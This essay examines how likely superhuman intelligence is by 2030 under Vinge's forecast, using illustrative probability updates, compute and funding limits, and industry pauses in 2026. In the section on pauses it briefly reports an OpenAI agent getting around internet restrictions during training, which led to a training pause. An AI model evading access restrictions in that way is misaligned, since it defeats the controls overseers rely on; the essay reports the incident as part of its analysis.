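Anyone who shared Vinge's confidence in 1993 should be less confident now, because 22 of the window's 26 years have passed without superhuman intelligence arriving. How much less depends on numbers he never gave, so the ones below are illustrative assumptions.

Suppose that someone in 1993 put 90 per cent on superhuman intelligence arriving between 2005 and 2030, spread evenly over those years, 5 per cent on an earlier arrival, and 5 per cent on a later one or none. Each year from 2005 to 2030 then has about 3.5 per cent, and the last four, 2027 to 2030, have 13.8 per cent together. Since the earlier years have passed without an arrival, only that 13.8 per cent and the 5 per cent for later or never remain, so the chance of arrival by 2030 is 13.8 ÷ 18.8, or about 73 per cent. If the forecast had instead put 80 per cent on 2005 to 2030 and 10 per cent on each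 side, the chance would be about 55 per cent.

The even spread is not very realistic. Computers were expected to keep getting faster, so someone who accepted Vinge's argument had reason to put more weight on later years. The next table compares an even spread with one in which the chance rises steadily, so that 2030 is 26 times as likely as 2005, and one in which it falls at the same rate.

| Spread across the window | 90% in the window, 5% later or never | 80% in the window, 10% later or never |
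|---|---|---|
| Even | 73% | 55% |
| Rising | 83% | 69% |
| Falling | 34% | 19% |

A spread of probability that rises toward 2030 is more favorable to Vinge because it puts less of the probability in years that have already passed. But he seems to have expected the event by about 2023, so his own view falls somewhere between the rising and falling cases.

Small changes in the probability placed on "later or never" affect the result more than the shape of the distribution does. If the first forecaster had put nothing before 2005 and 10 per cent on later or never, the even spread would give 58 per cent instead of 73. It is also odd to give all the years after 2030 only 5 per cent when 2030 alone gets 3.5, because someone who thought the event fairly likely in December 2030 would not think it so unlikely in the following decade. The sudden drop after 2030 comes from treating "I'll be surprised"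 as a probability, and it makes all these percentages too high.

These estimates are also incomplete, because they account only for the fact that superhuman intelligence has not yet arrived. Suppose that progress as fast as that of 2026 is three times as likely if superhuman intelligence is coming by 2030 as it is otherwise. Someone who put the chance at 55 per cent before considering that progress should raise it to 79 per cent. Someone who started at 10 per cent, closer to the institute's panel, should raise it to 25 per cent, and someone who started at 25 per cent should raise it to 50 per cent. The factor of three is a guess, but the example shows why people who agree about the recent evidence can still disagree about the date.

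Superhuman intelligence seems to have a chance of between a third and a half of arriving by the end of 2030, if nothing slows the work. The chance should be lower under Vinge's strict 2007 wording, which excludes a machine that falls short of people in even one respect, and higher for a machine that only has to do AI research better than people.

### Chips, power and money

In 2024 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI studied whether electric power, chip production, the supply of data, or delays in passing signals between chips would stop training runs from growing until 2030. They concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by then if companies were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. Power and chip production were the tightest limits.

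That would leave just enough room for two more steps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. At its peak of about 10²¹ operations per second, the Colossus 2 data centre would need more than six years for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations. Finishing in 100 days would take a site about 23 times as powerful. If the computing power of the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, one that powerful will exist in the middle of 2029. Real training reaches only part of peak speed, and at a third of peak the date moves to mid-2030. A developer who needed all 2 × 10²⁹ operations would then have time for one attempt before the end of 2030.

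Toby Ord expects the slowdown to begin earlier, from about 2027, partly because reinforcement learning now takes a much larger share of the computing in a training run. When it took 1 per cent, a developer could use ten times as much and add only 9 per cent to the total. Once it takes half, using ten times as much makes the whole run five and a half times as large. Further gains then require as much computing as a new generation of models.

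AI companies could run short of money for training before they run short of electricity. The AI Futures Project notes that Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, and estimates that it now grows five- to sevenfold a year. Training compute grows about fourfold a year, so revenue growing that fast can pay for it. But a company with $50 billion in annual revenue that grew sixfold a year would take in more than $10 trillion a year after three years, around a tenth of the world economy. Growth must slow well before that unless AI has transformed the economy by then, in which case Vinge's forecast would probably already have come true.

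Kurzweil's standard reply to such arguments is that when one technology levels off, a new one takes over and the overall curve continues. Computing has behaved like this before. But his argument doesn't establish when the next technology will arrive, and a five-year gap would be enough to delay superhuman intelligence past 2030. Better algorithms are more likely than new hardware to keep progress going, because they need no new factories. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether AI can speed up AI research while the supply of chips stays fixed.

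### Pauses and calls to slow down

AI companies paused some of their work several times in 2026. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it paused one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training. Press Trust of India reported that the company then paused all other training with tool use for its most capable models, and Reuters reported that it had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for release in October. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so the longest of these interruptions lasted only weeks.

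On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and spoke of gaining "an extra year or two". According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not. Lifland and his colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think no company is on track to make a Superhuman AI Researcher safe. In November the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also called for a pause.

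A delay of that length would matter a great deal to a forecast that already puts arrival close to 2030. In the 73 per cent example, a one-year delay reduces the chance of arrival by 2030 to 55 per cent, and a two-year delay reduces it to 37 per cent. The effect on Lifland's forecast is much smaller. If Top-Expert-Dominating AI would otherwise come in 2027, a two-year delay would move it to 2029, still within Vinge's window.

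According to Vinge's 2018 wording, only the end of civilisation could postpone superhuman intelligence. Taken literally, this means any deliberate delay would prove him wrong, even one from March to May 2028. But nobody could detect so short a delay, and superhuman intelligence would still arrive by 2030, as he forecast. The pauses of 2026 therefore do not refute him.

They also fit Vinge's argument that competition would defeat any ban. OpenAI stopped and then released a stronger model. ETV Bharat notes that METR found Anthropic moving at twice its old speed during the same months that its chief executive was asking everyone to slow down. Fisher and Severini add that believing a breakthrough is near increases competitive pressure, because being first seems more valuable.

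If the leading companies and governments agreed to hold back for two years, and this delayed a superhuman machine until 2032, Vinge would be wrong both about the date and in his argument that nobody could delay it. It would be hard to prove that the slowdown caused the delay, because Ord could attribute it to the cost of computing, and no one could rerun the years without the agreement.
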